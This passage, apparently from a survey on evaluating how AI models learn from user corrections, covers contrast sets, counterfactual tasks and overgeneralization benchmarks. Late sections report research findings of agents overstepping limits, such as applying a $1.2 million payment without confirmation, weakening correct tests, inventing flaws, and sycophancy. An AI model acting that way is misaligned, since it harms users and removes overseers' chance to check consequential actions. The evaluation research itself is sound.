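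These skills raised scores on the old tasks for seven of ten models, but on the new tasks for only one, by a single task out of 90. Many of the differences for individual models are small enough to be chance. Even so, anyone who tested only on the old tasks would have concluded that the skills usually helped. On average, agents did better on the new tasks with summaries of their earlier attempts than with skills, so the way they wrote the lessons down was probably part of the problem.

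### Sequences of tasks and counts of edits

Another kind of benchmark gives feedback after every task in a series. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) introduced Rubric Feedback Bench, which has 42 scenarios, mostly writing tasks, in five categories. The model being tested can't see the rubric, a list of scoring criteria that might reward fragmented or poetic prose. After each text, a judge model gives feedback based on the rubric, and the tested model updates its notes.

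Gallego ran sequences of three related tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. After two rounds of feedback, the models with notes matched or beat a more expensive method in which a model criticizes and rewrites each text using the rubric. In a mixed run of 12 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and notes, and 0.52 without them.

A series like this resembles ordinary use and can show how many corrections a model needs. But the notes keep changing, so a good third text may reflect the first round of feedback, the second or both. To tell which, the evaluator can save a copy of the notes after each round and test every copy on the same held-out items. The same judge also gave both the feedback and the scores, using the same rubric, so a model could improve by learning that judge's preferences. It's safer to score with a different judge or, for something like a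 date format, with a simple text search.

*PAST-Bench* includes seven series in which the agent receives a correction to a fact, rule or procedure it already has. Later tasks check that the agent uses the new version and the old one doesn't reappear. All seven models scored 0.12 to 0.36 higher on these, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they could use their saved material.

Users' edits are another source of evidence, because users edit drafts as part of their normal work and should need to edit less as a model learns. PRELUDE, a 2024 system by Gao and colleagues, learns a user's preferences from such edits.

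The raw number of edits can mislead, however. Suppose a user fixes 6 of 8 dates in the first week and 2 of 2 in the second. The number of edits fell by two thirds, but the error rate (edits divided by dates) rose from 75% to 100%. Users also miss mistakes or get tired of fixing them, so somebody should check the dates they left alone.

### Real and simulated users

Corrections from real users are the most realistic, but they take time to collect. Users also respond to what each model produces, so two models rarely receive the same corrections. Researchers therefore often have a language model play the user. They can also record one set of corrections and give it to every system, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did for the methods they compared.

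Simulated users can easily be too helpful. Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from real sessions with coding agents and found 331 that corrected or clarified something. Of these, 135 (41%) pointed out a problem without saying what the user wanted. "That date looks wrong" would be such a message. A simulator that always supplies the right format makes learning easier than it would be with many real users.

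In LiveAsset, the simulated user has access to the user's hidden preferences and the task's scoring criteria. It usually raises one problem or a few related ones at a time, and points to a specific fault where it can. The agent gets the messages but not the criteria. Before sending each message, the software checks that the message is grounded in the interaction, covers the chosen requirements and adds no others.

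Even with these checks, repeating a task doesn't test transfer. When Liu, Wang and colleagues reran the original tasks, they scored the requirements raised during the corrections. On a set of research and reporting tasks, GPT-6 Luna met 80% of those requirements with the full record in its prompt and 22% without it. These scores measure how well the agent follows what the user has already told it about the same task.

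For tests on new items, a few precautions help keep the answers out of simulated corrections:

- Give the simulator the corrected example and a description of the user, but none of the test items.
- Search the corrections and the saved notes for test answers such as "2 July 2026."
- Look for words that state the scope. "Do this in emails too" turns the email item into a test of following instructions.
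- Remove the date from a test item's source material and run the item anyway. If the model still writes the right date, the answer has leaked.

Some real users' corrections are also worth testing with the same items. If the model does much worse with these than with simulated corrections, the simulated user was probably giving it too much help.

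## Changing the example or the rule to see what the model relied on

Held-out tasks show how far a correction generalizes, but a new email or project plan differs from the corrected report in several ways at once. Returning to the corrected report and changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a mistake much clearer, as long as memorization and the intended rule lead to different answers after the change.

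### Four changes to the date example

The first three rows of the table keep the user's original correction. In the last row, the evaluator changes the correction so that the user rejects "14 March 2026" and asks for 03/14/2026.

| What changes | Test item | If the model memorized the fix | If it learned the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail | The meeting moves to 03/15/2026 | 03/15/2026 or 14 March 2026 | 15 March 2026 |
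| The detail the rule depends on | The same text goes to a colleague, not the client | 14 March 2026 | 03/14/2026 |
| The wording of the request | "A write-up for the people who hired us" replaces "the client report" | 03/14/2026 or 14 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 |
| The direction of the correction | A new client report has a deadline on the second of July | Whatever format the model would use anyway | 07/02/2026 |

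The day of the meeting is irrelevant because it changes the date the model writes but not the format. A model that memorized the fix may leave the new date in slashes. It may also paste in the old date, which is worse because the client arrives a day early.

### Minimal pairs

Sending the same text to a colleague changes only the reader, but it reverses the right answer. The two versions are a *minimal pair*, two items that are as alike as possible except for the detail that decides the answer. Linguists use the term for two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat."

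A model can get one half of the pair right without having learned the rule. A model that ignored the correction leaves the slashes in both versions, which is right only for the colleague's, while a model that converts every date gets only the client's version right. Both score 50% if the evaluator counts items separately, but zero if a pair counts only when both halves are correct.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made this a general method. To build a *contrast set*, researchers take an ordinary test item and edit it slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. *Contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for 10 datasets and tested models that were at or near the best of the time. Four of the results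 were:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a movie review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Checking a statement against two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Answering questions that need arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Working out which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task shows why the pairs matter. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders," the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks." If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded." The model was right 65% of the time on one version and 46% on the other, so if its mistakes were unrelated, it would have got both right about 30% of the time. It got both right only 17% of the time because it tended to pick the same word regardless of the phrase.

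The edits took one to three minutes each for most datasets, so a few dozen date pairs can be written in an afternoon. Gardner and colleagues advise writing them without looking at the model's answers, because looking would bias the test toward one model's quirks. They also point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures, since a model that passes every pair may still fail on an edit nobody tried.

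### Rewording the request

If the model gets the date wrong when the request is reworded, the fix depends on the user's phrasing. A correct date doesn't show that the model learned the rule, since a memorized fix can still work after rewording.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded exam questions to check whether models had memorized them. They took 100 questions from MMLU, a widely published multiple-choice test, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The paraphrase used different words for the same question. The *indirect reference* described the main people or things without naming them, as in "the people who hired us" for "the client". Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

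The change in accuracy varied widely by model and subject. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o went from 58.8% to 59.4% and did best on the paraphrases, at 67.7%. GPT-4o had written those paraphrases, which may have helped it. Accuracy fell by about 20 points in law and ethics but only 2 in history.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Reddy M and Karmakar report an average drop of 7 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, although both figures should come from the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a problem with the test setup. An indirect reference can also make a question harder, since the model has to work out who or what it describes. In the date example, a model that writes slashes for "the people who hired us" may have failed to identify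 them as the client. The evaluator can check by asking, in a separate copy of the session, who will read the document.

### Reversing the correction

Suppose a model spells out the month in 95% of new client reports after the original correction. The correction may have transferred to new reports, or the model may write most dates that way for everybody. Reversing the correction distinguishes the two explanations.

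The evaluator prepares two conversations. In one, the draft says 03/14/2026 and the user asks for 14 March 2026. In the other, the two formats are swapped. In both, the model then writes the same new reports from source notes that give dates in a third format, such as 2026-07-02, so copying the dates from the notes is always wrong.

If the correction has no effect, the model spells out the month in some share p of the reports whichever way the user corrected it. It then scores p after the original correction and 1 − p after the reversed one, and the two scores add up to 100%. Anything above that is the effect of the correction:

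effect = score after original correction + score after reversed correction − 100%

A model that scores 95% and 5% has learned nothing from the user. One that scores 95% and 60% shows an effect of 55 points, because it spelled out the month 95% of the time when the user wanted that and 40% of the time when the user didn't. The formula assumes the model uses only these two formats. Answers in any other format lower the total, so the evaluator should count them separately.

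The reversed score will often be lower, because models follow requests less reliably when those requests go against habits from training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested this with 1,012 questions in Chinese and English, including requests to avoid common formatting such as bullet points and paragraph breaks. On the English formatting questions, GPT-5 scored 73%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57% and Claude 4 Opus 47%. Those models are more than a year old, but they failed to follow instructions that users had stated outright. A low reversed score can therefore mean that the model inferred the rule but didn't follow it. This is one reason to include a stated-rule condition, a control in which the evaluator tells the model the rule.

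### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used larger reversals to study whether models reason or repeat what they saw in training. They changed the usual conditions of 11 tasks that models did well, but kept the method of solving them the same. They called the new versions *counterfactual tasks*. One was chess with the starting places of the knights and bishops swapped. Another was a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

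Their best-known example is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes 10, so the answer is 100. A model that has memorized ordinary sums would answer 89, while a model that follows the general procedure for adding would get 100.

Wu and colleagues also gave the models a *comprehension check*, a much easier question that a model should get right only if it is working under the new conditions. For addition, they asked which number comes next. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when it reasoned step by step.

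| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Addition, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Addition, 16 examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually understood base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. Its accuracy on them was still far above zero, and 16 worked examples raised it to 88%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine some general skill with procedures that work only under the usual conditions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports similar drops in two small models, from 75% to 41% and from 64% to 36%, when a problem's premise contradicted known facts.

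### MatheMagic: hiding the new rule

Wu and colleagues told the models which base to use, so they mainly tested whether models could apply a rule. A user who corrects a date without giving a reason leaves the model to infer the rule. *MatheMagic* compares the two situations on the same problems.

It takes simple sums from a school mathematics dataset and alters them with one of nine rules. One rule adds a fixed number to every result, so 123 + 10 might equal 138. Another reverses the digits of every number before and after the calculation, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01 = 322, and the answer is 223. Other rules swap two digits, make the result negative or use the plus sign for multiplication. The software generates new questions from a random seed, so a model can't have memorized them. The main experiments used five sets of 405 questions.

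GPT-4o-mini got 47.3% right with 512 examples and no stated rule, compared with 71.4% with the rule and no examples. GPT-5 was the exception, doing better with the examples (87.7%) than with the rule (83.7%). It reached 73.7% with only eight examples, so inferring these rules was much easier for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o-mini.

About 20% of the questions have the same answer under the new rule as in ordinary arithmetic. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 if the plus sign means multiplication. Models given neither the rule nor examples scored about 20% by doing ordinary arithmetic. Some dates are also the same under either rule, such as 5 May 2026, which is 05/05/2026 whether the day or the month comes first.

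*MatheMagic* tests whether models treat strange sums as errors and ignore them, which might explain poor scores with examples. It compares a version in which all the examples follow one rule with an incoherent version in which each follows a different rule. A model that ignored strange examples would behave the same way in both. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of cases when the examples were incoherent, but in only 14.5% when they followed one rule, so it was evidently using the consistent examples. These figures exclude questions for which ordinary arithmetic gave the right answer.

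Some answers are wrong by the intended rule but sensible given the examples. To identify them, a second model turned the explanation for each wrong answer into a small program and ran it on every example the first model had seen. An answer counted as valid if the program reproduced both that answer and all the examples. Counting these answers as valid raised GPT-5's score by up to 59 points when it had seen a single example, but made almost no difference from 16 examples on. A model that fails after one correction has therefore often found a reasonable rule that isn't the user's.

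Qwen2.5 72B also made different mistakes as it saw more examples. It reverted to ordinary arithmetic less often but made more failed attempts at a new rule. An evaluator can sort wrong dates the same way. Old-format dates suggest the correction had no effect on that item, while a new but incorrect format suggests the model learned something other than the user's rule.

Training on the task didn't produce a general ability to infer rules. A version of Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on eight of the nine rules and tested on the one left out. It improved by 31 points when the omitted rule was the one for making results negative, but with most other rules omitted, it gained little or got worse.

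### Is the altered task simply harder?

In all these tests, a model may fail the altered version because it is harder, regardless of what the model memorized. Base 9 may be harder, for example, because its sums tend to have more digits than the same sums in base 10. *MatheMagic* reports some evidence for this explanation. Even with the base stated and 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got only 43.6% of the base-conversion questions right, compared with 85.3% for reversed digits.

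The most detailed argument about difficulty concerns puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, and "x y l k" becomes "x y l w," then "b f z t" should become "b f z n." Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) recount in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* that Lewis and Mitchell found GPT models did much worse on such puzzles than on ones with the normal alphabet, while people did about equally well on both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) added comprehension checks. The models could usually name the next or previous letter in a scrambled alphabet, so they apparently understood it.

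Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles also require counting positions in a list, which models of the time did badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. But the version with code could also reason at length, while the version without code had to give only its answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning.

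A comprehension check therefore shows that the model registered the new condition, but not that it can carry out every step. For the reversed date correction, the evaluator could ask in a separate session which format the user wanted for the March meeting. If the model can't answer correctly, its failure on the July deadline is weak evidence about generalization.

Matching the difficulty of the two versions is a stronger answer, and there are several ways to do it:

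- **Test people on both versions.** Gardner and colleagues did this for four datasets. Human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items, and in each case the model's score fell by more. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, likewise used people's results to confirm that their scrambled-alphabet puzzles were valid.
- **Use several altered versions.** GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11, although base 16 is further from ordinary arithmetic and needs six extra digits. Difficulty alone doesn't explain that well. Programmers often use base 16, so GPT-4 had probably seen more of it.
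- **Choose two conventions that are equally easy to apply.** Turning 2026-07-02 into 2 July 2026 takes about as much work as turning it into 07/02/2026, which makes a reversed date correction a fairer test than base 9.

Some newer models handle the scrambled alphabet well. Long and colleagues gave five models 1,200 puzzles each, half with neighboring letters and half with letters two places apart.

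| Model | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In earlier work, people averaged 51.5% on the harder half, and four of the five models beat that. The old finding that models can't handle an unfamiliar alphabet no longer holds for the best ones. But Long and colleagues used one scrambled alphabet throughout and didn't run the same puzzles with the normal one, so we can't tell from their scores how much the scrambling itself lowers accuracy. That alphabet has also been public since at least 2024, and the newer models may have seen it in training.

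### Does it look like the user's mistake?

A model may also understand an unusual request but decide that the user can't have meant it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, studied this with altered versions of well-known mathematics problems and puzzles. One described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model decided that they must be only temporarily infertile and solved the original Fibonacci problem, in which the rabbits multiply. Models sometimes assumed such changes were typing errors or bad translations, a behavior Jang and colleagues call *input distrust*.

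To separate this from misunderstanding, they calculated accuracy only over attempts in which the model's early reasoning showed it had understood the altered condition. Qwen3-32B got 75% of the original competition problems right but only 33% of the altered ones. Telling it that the problem had no typos and that it must follow the instructions raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording. So mistaking the alteration for a typo explains at most part of the drop.

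The puzzles also help answer the objection about difficulty, because Jang and colleagues made them easier than the originals. Qwen3-32B still got only 38% right by the same measure when it reasoned at length, compared with 74% when it didn't. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 66% and 80%. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model isn't always wrong to treat a reversed correction as a mistake, since users do make typing errors. The evaluator can avoid this problem by reversing a correction only when someone might plausibly want the opposite. For example, many American clients prefer 03/14/2026, so a request for that format should rarely look like a mistake. Any reason the user gives, such as the client's house style, should appear in both the original and reversed versions.

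### Rules with no habit behind them

A third option is an arbitrary rule that doesn't contradict anything the model already does. *MatheMagic* tried this by replacing the arithmetic signs with letters, so the model sees "5 A 4" and has to work out from the examples what A means. Its counterfactual version keeps the signs but changes their meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6% right in the arbitrary version but about 45% in the counterfactual one. The model has to infer much the same thing in both cases, so most of the difficulty came from the old meanings of the signs.

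In the date example, the user could ask for 14|March|2026. A model is very unlikely to write dates this way by habit, so even a few correct ones in new reports are good evidence that the correction had an effect. If the model uses this format in new reports but not the reversed one, habit is the likely obstacle. If it uses neither, it may have failed to infer the rule or failed to apply it. The odd format is more likely to look like a typing error, so the evaluator should test both corrections and ask the same comprehension question for each.

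## Testing cases where the rule should not apply

Transfer items can't reveal overgeneralization, because a model that writes every date like 2 July 2026, whatever the document, gets them all right.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models with a user's preferences in their prompt apply them where they don't belong. For example, a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. The benchmark pairs 10 invented users, each with five preferences, with 39 formal writing tasks. For each pair, human annotators decided which preferences suited the task. The table shows how often four models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences, and how often they applied unsuitable ones when the prompt also told them to be selective.

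| Model | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

The four models look about equally good when judged only on suitable preferences. Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead, although it applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. A low rate of applying unsuitable preferences isn't enough either. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest such rate of the ten models tested (38.5%), but it applied only half of the suitable preferences.

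All ten models could list the preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors. Emojis and nicknames were especially hard for models to leave out, perhaps because preferences for them look like simple formatting instructions. A date format is much the same kind of preference.

Newer models have since replaced all four in the table, but the last column still shows that results depend on the prompt as well as the model. One added instruction removed most of Gemini's errors and lowered its score on suitable preferences by less than four points. An evaluator who wants to know how a product behaves should therefore test with that product's own instructions.

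### Near-scope and unrelated items

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) introduced the division of test items into three kinds in *RLVF*. One piece of feedback in their study is to answer Python coding questions with only a code snippet. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in-scope because the feedback applies to it. "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" is near-scope because it is also about programming but should get a normal answer. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is unrelated to the feedback, so it is out-of-scope.

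Stephan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the near-scope prompts. It first listed categories of requests where the feedback might apply, then wrote prompts in each category that superficially resembled the feedback but shouldn't change the model's behavior. The unrelated prompts came from a general collection.

A test needs cases unrelated to the rule and cases that only seem related to it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies *over-personalization*, the use of personal information where it doesn't belong. Some of its questions have nothing to do with what the agent knows about the user, such as a question about web protocols from someone who likes cooking. Others, called *baiting*, are only superficially related, such as a basketball player asking how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly.

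Without any memory, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 on both the irrelevant and the baiting questions. With a simple system that looks up past conversations, it scored 78 on the irrelevant questions and 59 on the baiting ones, so a test without baiting questions would have missed much of the problem. With a more elaborate system called MemU, it scored about 38 on both, so the irrelevant questions alone would have been enough to reveal the problem.

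For the date correction, the items might look like this:

| Kind of item | Task | Correct output | Sign of overgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-scope, different reader | Memo to a colleague about a visit on 08/05/2026 | 08/05/2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Near-scope, different purpose | Spreadsheet column that a program will read | 08/05/2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Exception | Client report that quotes a contract dated 08/05/2026 | 08/05/2026 inside the quotation | 5 August 2026 inside the quotation |
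| Unrelated | Packing list for the user's weekend trip | The same kind of list as without the correction | A remark about date formats, or British spelling |

Every near-scope item has to give the model a chance to apply the rule where it shouldn't. A memo without dates doesn't test this, because even a model that converts every date would pass. Ideally, the item also forms a minimal pair with an in-scope one, differing only in the detail that determines whether the rule applies.

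Each case also needs a clear right answer. Three annotators labeled each case in *BenchPreS*, and Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases where all three agreed. They also left out situations such as writing to a former partner, where people's judgments depend on how they see the relationship.

The evaluator should also run each item without the correction. If the model already spells out the month in most memos, spelling it out after the correction isn't evidence of overgeneralization. Items unrelated to the rule matter most when the correction has changed the model's weights, since training on a narrow task can have broad effects.

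The scoring method also needs checking. TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built to store corrections, turns many of them into automatic checks. Before it uses a check, it generates examples that comply with the rule, examples that violate it and examples to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call then labels the examples without seeing the expected labels. The evaluator can test a date scorer in the same way, using a client email with a correct date, one with an incorrect date and a memo. A client email with no date should count as "not applicable" rather than as a success.

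### Combining the two scores

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which came from GPT-4. For each test prompt, GPT-4 or a simple rule compared the new answer with the original model's answer and gave a score from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that the new answer follows the feedback much better. They then calculated three figures:

- S_in is the average score on in-scope prompts.
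- S_out is the average size of the change on near-scope and unrelated prompts, ignoring its direction, because the model's behavior there shouldn't change at all.
- S_overall = (S_in + 1 − S_out) ÷ 2

Putting the feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it only where relevant, gave 0.677 on in-scope prompts and a change of 0.503 elsewhere:

S_overall = (0.677 + 1 − 0.503) ÷ 2 = 0.587

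Their own method, C3PO, generates example prompts from the feedback and fine-tunes the model on them. The training teaches the model to follow the feedback on in-scope prompts and to keep its original answers on the rest. It gave 0.563 and 0.150:

S_overall = (0.563 + 1 − 0.150) ÷ 2 = 0.7065

C3PO followed the feedback somewhat less well than prompting did, but changed far less of what it should have left alone. Which method is better depends on how much each part of the score counts, and counting them equally is a choice. Prompting would score higher if in-scope performance counted more than about three times as much as leaving other answers unchanged. A user who would rather fix a few dates by hand than send a broken file to the accountants has reason to give more weight to leaving other answers unchanged.

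The combined score also does not show which kind of failure occurred. A model that ignores the feedback (S_in = 0, S_out = 0) and a model that applies it perfectly everywhere (S_in = 1, S_out = 1) both score 0.5. One training method in the study, which used only in-scope examples, scored 0.4045, which by this measure is worse than ignoring the feedback. The evaluator should therefore always report both parts alongside the total.

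Near-scope and unrelated prompts also need separate scores. If a model changes its behavior by 0.6 on near-scope prompts and not at all on unrelated ones, the average of 0.3 makes the problem look half as large as it is on near-scope prompts. Random variation can inflate S_out because changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Comparing two sets of answers from the unchanged model would show how much of the score is noise.

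The study used Mistral 7B, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. When Stephan and colleagues had the model first reason about whether the feedback applied, S_out fell to 0.246, but S_in also fell, to 0.402. *BenchPreS* found a much smaller drop in rule-following where the rule applied when models became more selective. This suggests that newer models are better at following a rule where it applies and ignoring it elsewhere, at least when the prompt reminds them to.

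### When the saved note is too broad

If a model changes the date in a memo, *The Memory Trap* offers a formal way to tell whether it wrote too broad a note or applied a good one too widely. Let H be the original conversation and m the text saved from it, and let π be the agent. Liang and colleagues define three sets of situations:

- sc(H) contains those in which the user's instruction really applies.
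- sc(m) contains those that the saved text covers as written.
- sc_π(m) contains those in which the agent acts on the saved text.

*Write-time overgeneralization* means that sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Suppose the agent acts on its memory in a situation x where the user's instruction doesn't apply. If x is in sc(m), the agent followed a note that was too broad. Otherwise, the agent went beyond the note, which is *read-time overgeneralization*.

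If the note says "Always write dates like 14 March 2026," an agent that changes the date format in the memo is following the note. If the note says "In client reports, write dates like 14 March 2026," the same change is a read-time error. A bad note can cause many errors even if the agent reads it perfectly. For example, if 30% of a user's dates are outside client text, an agent that follows the "Always" note gets that 30% wrong.

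Liang and colleagues compared agents that had no memory, a transcript of the original conversation, or a note the agent had written itself. The transcript adds nothing to what the user said, so they count any overgeneralization from it as arising when the agent reads it.

#### Permission to skip a question

In the main experiment, agents did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." With six versions of that reply, there were 120 sessions per model. The agent wrote a note and then, in a fresh session, it received a much higher-stakes task. A model judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

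In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the issue with the user in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten runs when its memory contained a note from an earlier deletion chore.

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the rate of unsafe actions rose from under 1% without memory to between 35% and 81% with notes, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The table shows results for the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user first, averaged across everyday and coding tasks.

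| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

For the first three models, notes did far more harm than transcripts, so much of the problem probably arose when the agent condensed the conversation into notes. Opus 4.8 did equally badly with either, so rewriting its notes might not help much. But in tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, transcripts were about as harmful as notes for Sonnet 4.6 and both Opus models.

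The notes were usually too broad. Liang and colleagues rated 599 of them on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions affecting others. Of the notes they rated, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions."

The notes also often omitted explicit limits. In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here," and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task. Omitting "here" is the same mistake as omitting "in client reports."

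Reading the notes wasn't a reliable way to predict behavior. Notes rated in the lower three levels for breadth led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Evaluators still have to run the near-scope items even when a note looks narrow.

The ratings of some notes are open to objection because the researchers, not the users, decided what the permission covered. "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably cover all routine chores. The objection applies less to the unsafe actions, since hardly anyone would take the permission to cover a $1.2 million payment.

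A more serious gap for measuring learning is that every later task was outside the permission's scope. Fable 5's low rate could mean that it stayed within the limits in its notes or that the notes had little effect on its behavior. A test with another harmless chore would help to separate these explanations by showing whether it still asked for confirmation.

#### Kindness and rigor

Other experiments in *The Memory Trap* suggest that Fable 5 doesn't simply ignore its notes. Users described a painful event and asked for kindness, or described harm from careless feedback and asked for rigor. The agent wrote a note and later judged unrelated work.

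Notes about kindness made all five Claude models more likely to prefer the user's poem over a better one, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 also missed more errors in the user's mathematics (29%, compared with 22% without memory). Across all four task types, the notes shifted judgments significantly in the user's favor in 14 of 20 comparisons.

Notes about rigor had the opposite effect. Without memory, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With the notes, Fable 5 did so for 54%, Opus 4.7 for 60% and Sonnet 5 for 64%. All five models also gave lower grades to correct proofs.

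These results are only partly about scope. A user who asks for strict feedback on one essay may well want it on the next argument too, so the fault is that the models invented problems instead of looking harder for real ones. A test of "be more critical" should therefore include flawless work, just as a test of the date rule should include dates that are already right.

Liang and colleagues also found that notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests could lead agents to weaken correct tests later.

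Five of the six models were from Anthropic, and there were fewer results for the sixth, GPT-5.6. The researchers scripted the conversations and designed most of the later tasks to reveal harm, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens to ordinary users. The results still show that an accurate memory of a harmless request can be enough to cause the problem.

### Restraint or neglect?

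A model can avoid overgeneralizing by not using its memory at all. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *PersistBench*, which controls for this with 100 questions that a model needs its memory to answer well. Another 200 questions test whether a model's answers are influenced by saved facts from an unrelated part of the user's life. The other 200 test *sycophancy*, or unjustified agreement with the user's saved beliefs.

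The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant facts, about 98% for sycophancy and 16.5% for questions that needed memory. GPT-4o appeared to handle irrelevant facts well, with a failure rate of 13%, but it also failed on 53% of the questions that needed memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the irrelevant-fact cases and 2% of the questions that needed memory, which is much better evidence that a model can tell the two situations apart.

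The high failure rates partly reflect how the researchers built and scored the test. An automated search favored questions that made models fail, and on the first two sets a model failed a question if any of its three answers was bad. If a model gives a bad answer one time in five, and its answers are independent, it fails about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). *OP-Bench* has a similar bias, because its reviewers kept only questions where an answer with memory was worse than one without. Both benchmarks are better for comparing models than for estimating how often users will see these errors.

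Filtering out less relevant memories has the same trade-off. When Pulipaka and colleagues kept only memories whose text was similar enough to the question, the strictest setting reduced failures from irrelevant facts from 50% to 0% but raised failures on questions that needed memory from 20% to 97%. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of screening or condensing retrieved memories, and those that most reduced over-personalization often made agents worse at recalling useful facts.

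Similarity is also a poor guide to near-scope cases, which are designed to resemble the original. A memo about a meeting on 14 March looks much like the corrected report, so a similarity-based filter would probably retrieve the date rule for both. A test of such a filter should therefore use in-scope and near-scope items that are about equally similar to the saved note.

### Exceptions and withdrawn rules

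Users often add limits after the first correction. Suppose the user tells the model, "Leave the dates in quotations alone." The evaluator should test quotations from new contracts and a client report that paraphrases a contract. A model that leaves slashes in the paraphrased dates has applied the exception too broadly.

A one-time exception shouldn't cancel the rule. If the user says "use slashes in this one," the next client report should go back to the "2 July 2026" format. In TellOnce, the user's current instructions take priority over saved rules, but the software removes a rule only when the user explicitly takes it back. This is a sensible standard for the test too.

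Retracting a statement may not undo its effects. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents kept relying on users' dubious claims in later sessions. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The agent saves this as the user's preference and recommends keeping everything when the user later asks for a guide for clients.

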